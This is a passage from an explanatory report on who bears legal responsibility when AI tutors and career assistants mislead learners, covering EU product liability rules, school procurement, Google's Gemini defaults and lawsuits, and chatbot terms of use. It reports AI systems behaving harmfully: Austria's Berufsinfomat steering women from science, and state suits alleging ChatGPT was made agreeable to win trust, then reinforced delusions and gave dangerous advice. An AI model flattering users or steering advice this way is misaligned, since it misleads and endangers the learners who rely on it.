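Her caution leaves the argument open for other cases. In August 2026, a California federal judge told social media companies that algorithms which pick "interesting" content for users are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. But a chatbot writes sentences, which look much more like speech than a ranking of posts does. The defence seems strongest against a claim that a tutor expressed a harmful idea, and weakest against a claim that its maker should have checked a child's age.

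### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American judges are still working out whether software is a product. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that liability under the Directive is strict. In Britain, by contrast, a standalone AI tutor is unlikely to count as a product.

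The Directive spreads liability across the supply chain, so a learner doesn't always have to sue a company on another continent.

| Party | When it can be liable under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Product maker | When its tutor or career assistant is defective |
| Model developer | When its model is a defective component that makes the finished product defective |
| Importer or authorised representative in the EU | When the manufacturer is outside the EU |
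| School or other deployer | Usually not, unless it presents the product as its own or substantially modifies it |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, which should raise the standard for a children's tutor. They must also consider how a product may change if it keeps learning after release. While a company controls a product, it remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

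The company holds most of the evidence, so a court can order it to disclose what is relevant. The chemistry student must first present enough to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her medical records. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the tutor was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the tutor didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

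A further presumption applies to technically complex products. If the student would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to her injury, she may only have to show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they still help her considerably, since few families could afford to have experts examine a language model.

Even so, the mushroom problem also arises in European law. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The revised Directive's preamble similarly says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A company could argue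 that a tutor's reply is information too. The student's better answer is that software, which now counts as a product, generated the dangerous instructions.

Many learners will have to wait for these protections. An AI tutor already on the market before the starting date generally stays under the 1985 rules, which don't clearly cover software, although a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones. Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. If a country is late, a learner there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

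### Why a lost university place usually doesn't count

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Its preamble says that pure economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. For learners, the results look like this:

| What happens | Covered kind of damage? |
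|---|---|
| Fumes from a recommended experiment injure a student | Yes |
| A chatbot contributes to a student's diagnosed depression | Yes |
| A study app destroys a student's coursework files | Yes |
| A false deadline costs an applicant a university place | No |
| A career assistant recommends a lower salary to a woman | No |
| A tutor gives away answers and the student fails an exam | No |

American product law draws a similar line, generally leaving purely financial losses to contract law and claims for misrepresentation. This can produce odd results. If the chemistry student spends a month in hospital and loses a university place because of it, she may be able to claim for the lost place because it follows from her injury, but an applicant who loses the same place because of a false deadline can't.

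One argument for this limit is that companies could face too many claims, a concern that is stronger when they must pay even if they weren't careless. Clyde & Co warns insurers that a single defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of users at once. But the limit excludes most of the harm a career assistant is likely to cause. A ruined laptop would count as damage, but the earnings a woman could lose by following a skewed salary target would not, even though they could be worth far more than the laptop.

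A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, and it could have covered financial loss and discrimination where national law already allowed compensation for them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. An applicant misled about a deadline therefore still has to prove fault and causation under ordinary national law, without the help with evidence that the chemistry student would get.

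## What schools and public agencies answer for

An applicant who lost a university place to a false deadline can't use the new European product rules, so the obvious party to sue is the college that supplied the chatbot. The college decides whether to buy the chatbot, which documents and instructions it gets, who may use it, which features are on, who checks its answers and when to switch it off, although it doesn't control each reply. A court deciding whether the college took reasonable care will mostly examine those decisions.

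### Choosing the product

Much of a school's exposure comes from buying a chatbot and telling pupils to use it for homework or course choices, because this gives them a reason to rely on the answers. The school's defence then depends largely on the questions it asked before buying. A school has little to answer for when a pupil opens ChatGPT at home.

The Learning Agency's *Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech* (2026) sets out six principles for companies that make AI teaching tools. They include using teaching methods that research supports, giving the AI good teaching material, and designing the tool with students, teachers and families. Before buying an AI tutor, a school or agency can use these principles to ask which trial showed that students learned, whose material the tutor uses, and which students tried it before release.

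These guidelines have no legal force and address developers rather than schools. But a school that asked such questions and kept the answers can show what it knew. That record can also count against the school. If the company said it had tested the tutor only on adults, and the school gave it to 12-year-olds anyway, the school would have taken on a risk that the company had disclosed.

Few school districts have staff who can test a language model. Negligence law requires reasonable care in the circumstances, so a district with one technician can probably rely more on what the company says about its product than a buyer such as California State University, which spent about $17 million on its ChatGPT licence.

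### Austria's Berufsinfomat

After the purchase, the deployer or its contractor decides what information the assistant uses. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), launched the chatbot Berufsinfomat in January 2024 to help job seekers choose an occupation. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT technology, and the AI firm Goodguys developed the tool with AMS. Erasmus+'s *Erfahrungen Workshop KI in der BBB 28.5.2024* (2024), notes from a workshop for careers advisers, describes the product as ChatGPT plus AMS information.

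Berufsinfomat drew complaints almost at once. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an incident record dated 4 January, reports that the chatbot recommended science programmes to men and humanities to women. The record's summary is AI-generated, but Prietl (2024) also cites Berufsinfomat as an example of a chatbot that reproduces gender stereotypes.

AMS's own information could not have prevented this by itself. A chatbot can use official files to describe accurately what a physicist does and which training the job requires. But the bias was in which occupations the chatbot suggested to whom, and it could have occurred even if every fact about those occupations was correct. Users noticed the pattern within days, so a fairly small test with matched profiles before launch would probably have found it.

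AMS had good reason to run one, because some years earlier critics had attacked a separate AMS model that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work, partly because it scored women lower than otherwise similar men. AMS had also commissioned a study of AI in advising job seekers, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Beratungsprozess von arbeitssuchenden Menschen* (Griesbacher, Niederl and colleagues, 2023). It is dated December 2023, a month before the launch, which left little time to act on it.

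OpenAI trained the model, whose associations between gender and occupation are the most likely source of the stereotypes. Goodguys could have tested for them and written instructions against them. AMS chose the purpose and put its name on the result, and a job seeker would reasonably assume the advice was the agency's own. AMS therefore seems to bear the main responsibility, even if its contractor was better able to fix the problem. Legal liability is much less likely, since steering rarely involves a false statement and a woman steered away from physics could hardly prove what she would otherwise have earned.

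The complaints prompted efforts to correct the recommendations, according to the OECD record, and the chatbot stayed in service. The May 2024 workshop included it among the tools for careers advisers, with a warning that AI can misunderstand specialised terms and invent details. A correction after complaints doesn't show that the bias is gone. AMS would have better evidence if it repeated a matched test each time the underlying model changed, because an instruction that works on one version may fail on the next.

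### Who may use it and which features are on

A school may owe a duty of care to each group it allows to use a chatbot, and younger users need more protection. The features it turns on also affect its responsibilities. If it offers an open-ended chatbot rather than just a maths tutor, it should expect questions about self-harm as well as algebra.

Default settings complicate this because the company makes the first choice. Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* told schools that Gemini was off for teenage students until administrators turned it on. In August 2026, Google switched the chatbot on for many pupils who use Google Classroom, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). Parents and educators objected, although Google's launch guide describes a narrower change.

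On 3 November Google announced that it plans to reverse the default for school pupils' accounts next year. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will all be off until an administrator explicitly turns them on, according to *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced new school controls together with Guided Learning, which takes students through a problem step by step.

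Administrators can turn on each tool separately, but Search has AI features built in. A school that refuses all AI therefore also loses Google Search, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Google will cut off search access for students*. Pupils there will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. They will learn that the school turned Search off, but may not learn why.

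### The dispute over Google Search

The new condition conflicted with policies that the two largest US school districts had just adopted. In September, New York and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called Google's announcement a cynical effort to "hold school districts hostage". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools.

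The Los Angeles school district has removed some of Google's AI search features from students' devices, although Google has said that it can't take AI out of its search products. The district disabled AI Mode at the start of the school year, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). In November it also disabled AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, reportedly using another company's app. Staff still have access. The district made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents and students, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

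On 1 December, parents from eight states filed a proposed class action against Google, its AI unit DeepMind and its parent company Alphabet in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. The eight parents are suing for themselves and 11 children (Faisal, 2026, *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*). According to the complaint, about 35 million American children use the products in question for school.

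The parents suing Google are asking the court to make it remove Gemini from its education products or, failing that, let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). The complaint alleges that Gemini endangers children's learning and emotional development, and that Google abuses the trust of school districts. The parents are not seeking money, so they don't have to put a dollar value on what each child lost, but they still need a legal basis for the order. The court has not yet ruled on their claims.

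If the fallback request led to a separate switch for AI in Search, a school could protect pupils without giving up a search engine, but it could no longer say that Google left it no choice.

On the same day, dozens of members of Congress published a letter asking the Department of Justice and the FTC to investigate. They argue that Google is using its dominance in search to push Guided Learning into classrooms ahead of competing AI tutors, and is still refining the feature while children use it. Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, told senators the agency was taking the issue "very, very seriously" but would not say whether it had opened an investigation. Regulators can impose a substantial penalty without any family having to prove an injury. In 2019, Google's YouTube paid $170 million for illegally collecting young children's personal information.

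Google replied that it builds its tools to support classroom learning, not to maximise screen time, and that schools can manage access to them. It said it would review the parents' claims. Phillips had written in November that schools should control AI in their classrooms.

### A feature the school can't turn off separately

Google's account is accurate for Gemini, which a school can leave off without losing much. It is less convincing for Search, because a school can only choose between Google Search with AI and no Google Search.

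When the AI features were on by default, a school could say that it had never chosen them. Now an administrator has to turn Search on, which leaves a record of the decision. Having it off by default protects children at schools where nobody checks the settings, but it also moves responsibility from Google to the school.

How much responsibility should shift depends on what else the school could have done. Schools are considering other search providers, and Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles schools, has said the district isn't bound to Google's products. Los Angeles has also shown that blocking AI Overviews is possible. A court could ask why another large district didn't do the same. It should expect less of a small district, which may have no staff to install a blocking tool and keep it working as Google changes its pages.

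Whether a school knew of the risk also matters. In July 2026 Education Week reported on a critical study of AI in Google Search by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The researchers ran 2,600 searches and audited 2,100 of the sources Google's AI cited. Google said it couldn't replicate many of the results and that its own tests found better answers. A school can't settle that disagreement, but after the study and the suit over a North Carolina girl's school laptop, it would have difficulty claiming that nobody had raised the problem.

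A fair division of responsibility would make the school answer for turning Search on without considering alternatives, leaving pupils unsupervised and not telling parents. Google would answer for how the AI features behave, because only Google can change them, and for the consequences of bundling them with Search. The strongest objection is that a school under real pressure to accept the bundle hasn't chosen freely. That is a good reason to blame the school less, but it wouldn't excuse ignoring an alert about a particular child.

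### Checking the answers

A school that keeps students' conversations private can still test the assistant with its own questions. If 5% of the assistant's answers about deadlines are wrong, a staff member who asks 60 such questions and checks the answers against the official dates has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one error. The test takes perhaps an afternoon. It works only if the questions resemble students' own, and it has to include follow-ups that challenge correct answers, to check whether the assistant abandons them.

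A college that tests its chatbot has a duty to respond to what it finds. If it learns that the chatbot is giving students a wrong deadline and leaves it running, it is in a worse legal position than a college that never found the error. This may discourage colleges from testing, but a court can also treat a failure to test as careless.

Professional codes also apply when a human counsellor passes on an AI's advice. The American School Counselor Association's 2022 ethical standards require counsellors to select technology appropriately and to consider its limits and the confidentiality of students' information. Under the American Counseling Association's code, members must work only within their competence and obtain informed consent when they use technology in counselling. In Britain, the Career Development Institute's code requires impartial advice.

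Applied to AI, these rules mean that a counsellor shouldn't paste a student's psychological history into a public chatbot, or forward its list of universities without checking it for errors and obvious skew. Impartiality is a harder standard to meet because a counsellor who sees only one student's list can't tell whether the tool is steering students toward particular universities. Whoever bought the product has to check for that.

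A professional association can discipline its members but can't compensate a student. A court may use the association's professional code as evidence of what a careful counsellor would do. These codes lose most of their effect when a student uses a chatbot without a counsellor involved, because neither the software nor the company that made it belongs to the profession. A school that replaces counselling appointments with a chatbot therefore saves the cost of the appointments but also removes a layer of accountability.

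### When the product maker disappears

A school district can suddenly lose the supplier of its AI tool, as Los Angeles did in 2024. That March the district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to guide students and families through schoolwork and school services. AllHere, a small start-up, built it under a contract worth up to $6 million, of which the district had paid about $3 million. In June AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched the chatbot off. The company filed for bankruptcy that summer. In November federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

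The 74, an American education news outlet, reported claims by a former AllHere engineer that the chatbot had unnecessarily shared students' personal information with outside companies. Switching off a chatbot doesn't retrieve data it has already shared or correct advice that students have already followed. If Ed had given a student a wrong graduation requirement in April, the consequences could have appeared a year after AllHere stopped operating.

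By then the student would have had trouble suing the product maker. A bankrupt company divides its remaining assets among its creditors, and a person with an unproven claim may get little or nothing. The company that trained the underlying model would still exist, but it might owe the student no legal duty to get a local graduation rule right. The school district would then be the only solvent party with an obvious connection to the student.

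A school or agency can use its purchase contract to prepare for the company closing. The contract can require copies of conversation logs and test results, the return or deletion of student data, and insurance that covers claims made after the company closes. It can also require the company to deposit the software with a third party, which would release it to the buyer if the company failed. A deposit is less useful for a chatbot than for older software, because the buyer would still need access to the model and people who know how to maintain it. Keeping a human service that can take over is often the safest arrangement.

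### Contracts that shift the loss

An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to a contract to cover certain losses that the other suffers. If a student sues a college over a wrong answer, a broad indemnity could require the product's maker to pay the damages and legal fees. But the promise may be much narrower. The indemnities that large AI companies advertise to business customers have mainly covered copyright claims, and that coverage wouldn't help a college whose chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

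A *liability cap* limits the total that one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose a contract the size of California State University's, about $17 million for 18 months, had such a cap. The university could recover up to about $11.3 million, which would easily cover one student's lost scholarship. But if the chatbot gave 2,000 students a false course requirement and each lost $10,000, the damages would total $20 million, and the university would have to pay nearly $9 million itself.

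The student isn't a party to this contract, so the cap doesn't reduce her claim. It determines how the college and the company divide the bill. It also gives the company less reason to spend money preventing rare but widespread errors, because the company can lose no more than a year's fees.

Contracts can also shift a company's losses to the school, for example by requiring the school to obtain parents' consent and to cover the company's losses if it doesn't. Consent also matters in the Google dispute because Google's guide to AI in education says administrators can enable services outside its core school suite with parental consent. Many American public bodies can't lawfully promise to cover a company's unlimited losses, so the two sides have to negotiate a narrower clause or leave each loss with whoever suffers it.

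### Immunity for public bodies

A public college and a private one can face very different claims for the same false answer. American states protect their agencies and schools from many lawsuits, with exceptions that vary by state. In Texas, a school district's liability for negligence is essentially limited to accidents involving motor vehicles. Iowa allows many more claims, which is partly why Sain could sue over his counsellor's advice.

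California law is particularly unfavorable to a learner who receives false guidance from a public body. The state's Government Code protects public bodies from liability for an employee's misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. California courts have applied that protection mainly to financial losses, such as those caused by a wrong deadline.

A student might argue that the protection doesn't apply because a chatbot isn't an employee. But in California a public body is liable only under a statute, and the main statute makes it liable for what its employees do. She would therefore have to identify a careless employee, such as the administrator who never loaded the new deadlines. The college could then argue that her claim is still about misrepresentation.

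Many states also protect *discretionary* decisions, which are policy choices that legislators want officials to make without fear of being sued. A school board's decision to buy an AI tutor, or to offer it to all grades, could qualify. Routine work, such as updating a list of deadlines, is less likely to qualify. The decisions that affect the most students may therefore be the hardest to challenge in court.

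Immunity from damages generally doesn't protect the private company that made the product, and state immunity doesn't cancel a school's duties under federal discrimination law. Immunity also gives a student's lawyer a reason to focus on the company, even where the school's settings contributed more to the harm. The school is then held accountable mainly through its elected board, as in Los Angeles, where officials had to explain the district's AI settings at a public committee meeting.

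## What warnings and disclaimers achieve

A private company rarely has a public college's immunity, so it relies on warnings and contracts to limit its liability. Suppose a student asks a course-planning assistant whether she can drop English Literature and still qualify for a sports scholarship. A line under the chat box warns that AI can make mistakes. The assistant may add that it doesn't have this year's list of approved courses. The terms she accepted say the company isn't liable for wrong answers. The company may have published test results showing how often the assistant gets such questions wrong. People call all of these disclaimers, but they differ in what a student can learn from them and in how a court would treat them.

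| Statement | What the learner finds out | Possible legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| General notice that AI can err | Some answers are wrong, but not which ones | Makes relying on an answer look somewhat less reasonable |
| Specific warning beside a risky answer | What to check, and ideally where | Can defeat a claim for careless advice or failure to warn |
| Terms that exclude liability | Almost nothing about the advice | Can cap or block a claim by someone the contract binds |
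| Published test results | Where the product is weak | Shows what the company and its customers knew |

A general disclaimer appears under every answer, right or wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the disclaimer is a false alarm for 19 answers out of 20, and students have good reason to stop reading it. It may not help the company much in court either, since the German judges in Hamm rejected the defence that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

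A specific warning is much more useful than a general one, especially if it links to the official list. But it doesn't excuse a company for a design it could easily have made safer. An AI tutor for children that suggests a dangerous home experiment could be defective even if it warns about the fumes. Steering is also hard to warn about, because nobody can tell from a single conversation that the user's name changed the advice.

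Known weaknesses can be simple to publish. In May 2025, MagicSchool's *Terms of Service* said that the model behind its AI classroom tools had knowledge only up to late 2023, unless a tool was connected to the internet. A teacher could infer that an unconnected tool would lack the 2025 scholarship deadlines. Few students would find that sentence, so the main audience for published weaknesses is schools and product makers. A company that publishes a weakness can't later deny knowing about it, but hiding the weakness would be worse.

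### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover most ChatGPT users outside Europe, warn that "Output may not always be accurate" and require users to check it. Users rely on the answers at their sole risk. They must be at least 13, and those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. The terms exclude indirect and consequential losses and cap OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

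If a student with a free account missed a $2,000 scholarship, the cap would limit her claim to $100. She might recover nothing, because OpenAI could argue that a lost scholarship is a consequential loss.

Other leading chatbots have similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six services offered European consumers in November 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people coded each set of terms against 59 questions. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, even to paying customers, and all of them made users responsible for the chatbot's output. All but Google supplied the service "as is". Some of the companies have since revised their terms, but Pandit and colleagues found in a preliminary check that several of the main problems remained.

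Khan Academy's terms, in a copy on Khan Academy Pakistan's website, make users solely responsible for their "User Content", which includes both what they type to an AI feature and what it returns. Khan Academy disclaims responsibility for the accuracy and usefulness of this content. A wrong explanation from Khanmigo, its AI tutor, therefore counts as the student's own material, even though Khan Academy wrote the tutor's instructions and the student may have typed only "help".

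Khan Academy tells users in its guidelines, "Your judgment always comes first". It also wants learners under 18 to use its AI with guidance from a trusted adult. The advice about judgment is sensible for a teacher checking a lesson plan, but a student often needs a tutor because she can't yet judge whether the algebra is right.

Schools can face the same small liability cap as individuals. Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) for ChatGPT for Teachers, a teacher confirms that the school has authorised them to accept the terms on its behalf. The cap is again $100 or a year's fees. A school whose staff sign up one by one for a free product could recover far less than a university that negotiated its own contract.

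### Why the terms may not hold

Many users of AI tutors are children, and in most American states someone who enters a contract before turning 18 can cancel it while still a minor or within a reasonable time afterwards. A student who cancels may lose her account, but the company could then struggle to enforce the contract's cap on its liability against her.

A minor's right to cancel a contract has limits. In A.V. v. iParadigms (2008), four high school students sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that their schools required them to use. A federal judge in Virginia held the students to Turnitin's terms because they had used the service and kept its benefits. An appeals court later decided the case on copyright grounds without ruling on the contract. A company could use the judge's reasoning against a student who used an AI tutor all year and cancelled only after something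 went wrong.

Companies also try to bind parents. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a Khan Academy clause under which a parent accepts the terms for the child and becomes liable for all the child's use. American courts disagree about whether a parent can give up a child's right to sue before any injury.

Consumer law restricts these contracts for adults too. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that several chatbot terms may fail this test. Users take on responsibility for the output but control only what they type, while the company controls the model, its hidden instructions and its filters. Their case is persuasive, but only a court can decide whether a particular term is unfair. No contract term can exclude a company's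 liability under the EU's new product liability rules.

OpenAI offers European consumers noticeably better terms, as a comparison with OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* shows:

| | Most users outside Europe | Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None ("as is") | "reasonable skill and care" |
| Fixed cap on compensation | $100 or a year's fees | None for personal use |
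| Where disputes go | Arbitration or small claims court | Local courts |
| Governing law | California | The user's home jurisdiction |

The promise of care in OpenAI's European terms could matter a great deal for career and university advice. Negligence and product liability law often exclude purely financial losses, but contract law regularly covers them. A student in Dublin who lost a university place because of a false deadline could argue that OpenAI broke its promise. She would still have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI would point to the warning about accuracy, which is the same in both versions of the terms.

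### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI updated its *Usage policies* in October 2025. The updated version prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Many people on social media concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied that the rule was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour was unchanged (Muldowney and Bender, 2025, *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*).

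If a model keeps answering questions that its terms of use prohibit, the terms do more to assign blame than to prevent bad advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users.

The rule now applies more narrowly, to product makers rather than to someone who asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Product makers also may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

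Ordinary career and university guidance probably falls outside the rule, because in most places nobody needs a licence to suggest a degree or comment on a CV. American public schools usually require their counsellors to hold a state credential, but that is a condition of the job, and a relative or private coach can legally give the same advice without one. Some related topics are regulated, however. For example, people generally need authorisation to give immigration advice professionally in the UK, so an assistant that gave tailored advice on student visas there could fall under the rule.

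A separate OpenAI rule does mention education and employment, and forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in these areas without human review. A tool that rejected applicants or submitted university applications with nobody checking would probably break this rule, but an assistant that suggests courses and leaves the choice to the student probably wouldn't. Neither rule gives a misled student a right to compensation. However, OpenAI can cut off a product maker that breaks either rule, and a student's lawyer could cite the rules as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

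### Whether people heed warnings

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a standing disclaimer. They gave 400 people either logic questions from the American law school admission test or images from which to estimate numbers. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, while others saw uncertain passages highlighted or advice that only hinted at the answer.

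These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they generally didn't improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad, so people also rejected more correct advice. For a student with no other adviser, ignoring a correct deadline because of a warning is as harmful as trusting a false one.

Expressing uncertainty in the answer itself seems to work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance, so small changes in phrasing may matter.

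Links to sources can help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. This supports Carolina Guide's practice of citing the university policy behind each answer. The finding about explanations is less encouraging for AI tutors, because they spend most of their time explaining.

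None of these experiments involved students making real decisions about courses or jobs, and people may check more carefully when a university place is at stake. They may also check less after months of mostly correct answers, an effect that a single session can't measure.

Warnings inside answers can also disappear as models change. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same medical questions to successive generations of language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Some of the lost disclaimers were probably unneeded boilerplate, but a product maker that relies on the model to warn students should test for the warning after every update.

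### Whether career steps are the user's own responsibility

Euroguidance is a European network that supports careers advisers. *The Dark Side of the Algorithm*, an article on its website, is by Anna Puhachova, a Ukrainian career counsellor and ambassador for the network's centre in Ukraine. The article states that "the responsibility for any career steps lies exclusively with the user". Puhachova therefore advises users to check everything against official sources and, to avoid bias, to tell the AI to consider only their skills and interests and to ignore their age and gender.

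This is mostly sound as practical advice. Only the user knows what she wants from a career, and five minutes on an official website can prevent a serious mistake. The suggested instruction may also help. It resembles the one the researchers wrote for the neutral assistant in the career-plan experiment, but a learner has to know about the problem before she can ask the AI to avoid it.

Puhachova's sentence goes too far as a claim about who is responsible. A user can check a deadline but can't check whether a man with the same CV would have received a higher salary target. Muldowney and Bender argue that companies should be held responsible for bad medical and legal advice because they design chatbots to sound convincing, and the same reasoning applies to career advice. Puhachova's sentence also doesn't describe the law, since Air Canada made a similar argument and lost.

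The two positions are easier to reconcile if responsibility depends on what each party can find out. It is fair to expect an adult user to check facts she can easily look up, while the company should answer for errors that only its own tests could reveal.

### Free tools and hidden interests

The warning "AI can make mistakes" can mislead users if the advice is skewed toward a paying sponsor, because it suggests random errors rather than a consistent bias.

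The Career Industry Council of Australia, which represents the country's career practitioners, raised this concern in April 2026 as free AI career coaching was arriving in secondary schools. In *When the Bot Is Free, Your Students Are the Product*, its executive director, Carney, argues that a company has to recover the cost of a free tool, typically through students' data, commercial partnerships or both. A tool might then favour partner institutions or careers that a sponsor has paid to promote. Carney calls this "engineered influence" and notes that Australia has no specific rules for AI in education that would require companies to disclose it.

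Carney doesn't show that any particular tool has done this, and the council's members have a professional interest in the outcome, since schools could use free tools instead of hiring them. But some recruitment agents earn a commission from universities when a student enrols, which gives them an incentive to build a chatbot that recommends the universities that pay. It could do so even if every fact in its answers were correct.

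Conversations may also have commercial value, since a 16-year-old's questions about which degree to take would interest many advertisers. Of the six services that Pandit and colleagues examined, only Microsoft's Copilot had terms indicating that the company might use what people typed and received for advertising.

Carney accepts that many students would otherwise get no guidance, and that human advisers are biased and make mistakes too. Carney wants to fund both advisers and good technology rather than accept a choice between a free bot and nothing. Until then, schools should ask who owns a tool, how the company makes money, who has independently tested it for bias, and how it corrects wrong advice and informs the students affected. Schools can ask these questions before they sign up, but a student who opens the tool at home can't. She would learn more from a disclosure such as "Universities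 pay us when you enrol" than from any warning about accuracy.

### When advertising contradicts the disclaimer

A company weakens its disclaimers if it advertises the same product as safe or expert. American regulators have long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline.

The Federal Trade Commission applied this approach to AI advice in its case against DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. The company settled, and a final FTC order in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. It also can't advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

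The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised "your personal college counsellor" without comparing its assistant with human counsellors. The FTC didn't have to show that any subscriber had lost a case, so a regulator could act even if no student could prove that bad advice had harmed her. However, a $193,000 payment won't deter a large AI company.

State governments have brought much larger cases against OpenAI. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks. The 83-page complaint also accuses the company of misrepresenting the product's safety and reliability (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). On 28 September, the state asked the court for a temporary injunction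 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans" when it claimed that ChatGPT was safe.

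According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI offered that figure in its defence, but the figure could help a misled student, because a company that knows teenagers use its product to learn will struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected them to rely on the answers.

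These suits centre on physical and psychological danger, so a state victory wouldn't establish that giving a wrong entry requirement is deceptive. But unlike a student, the states never accepted OpenAI's terms, so its $100 cap and arbitration clause don't bind them. They can also win changes to a product, not only money. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

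## How much responsibility falls on learners, parents and teachers

A company can tell users in its terms to check every answer, but whether a user deserves blame for not checking depends on what she could have known and done. The usual moral principle is that people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they could foresee and control it. According to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, to be responsible a person must know the relevant facts about what they are doing and be free to choose between alternatives.

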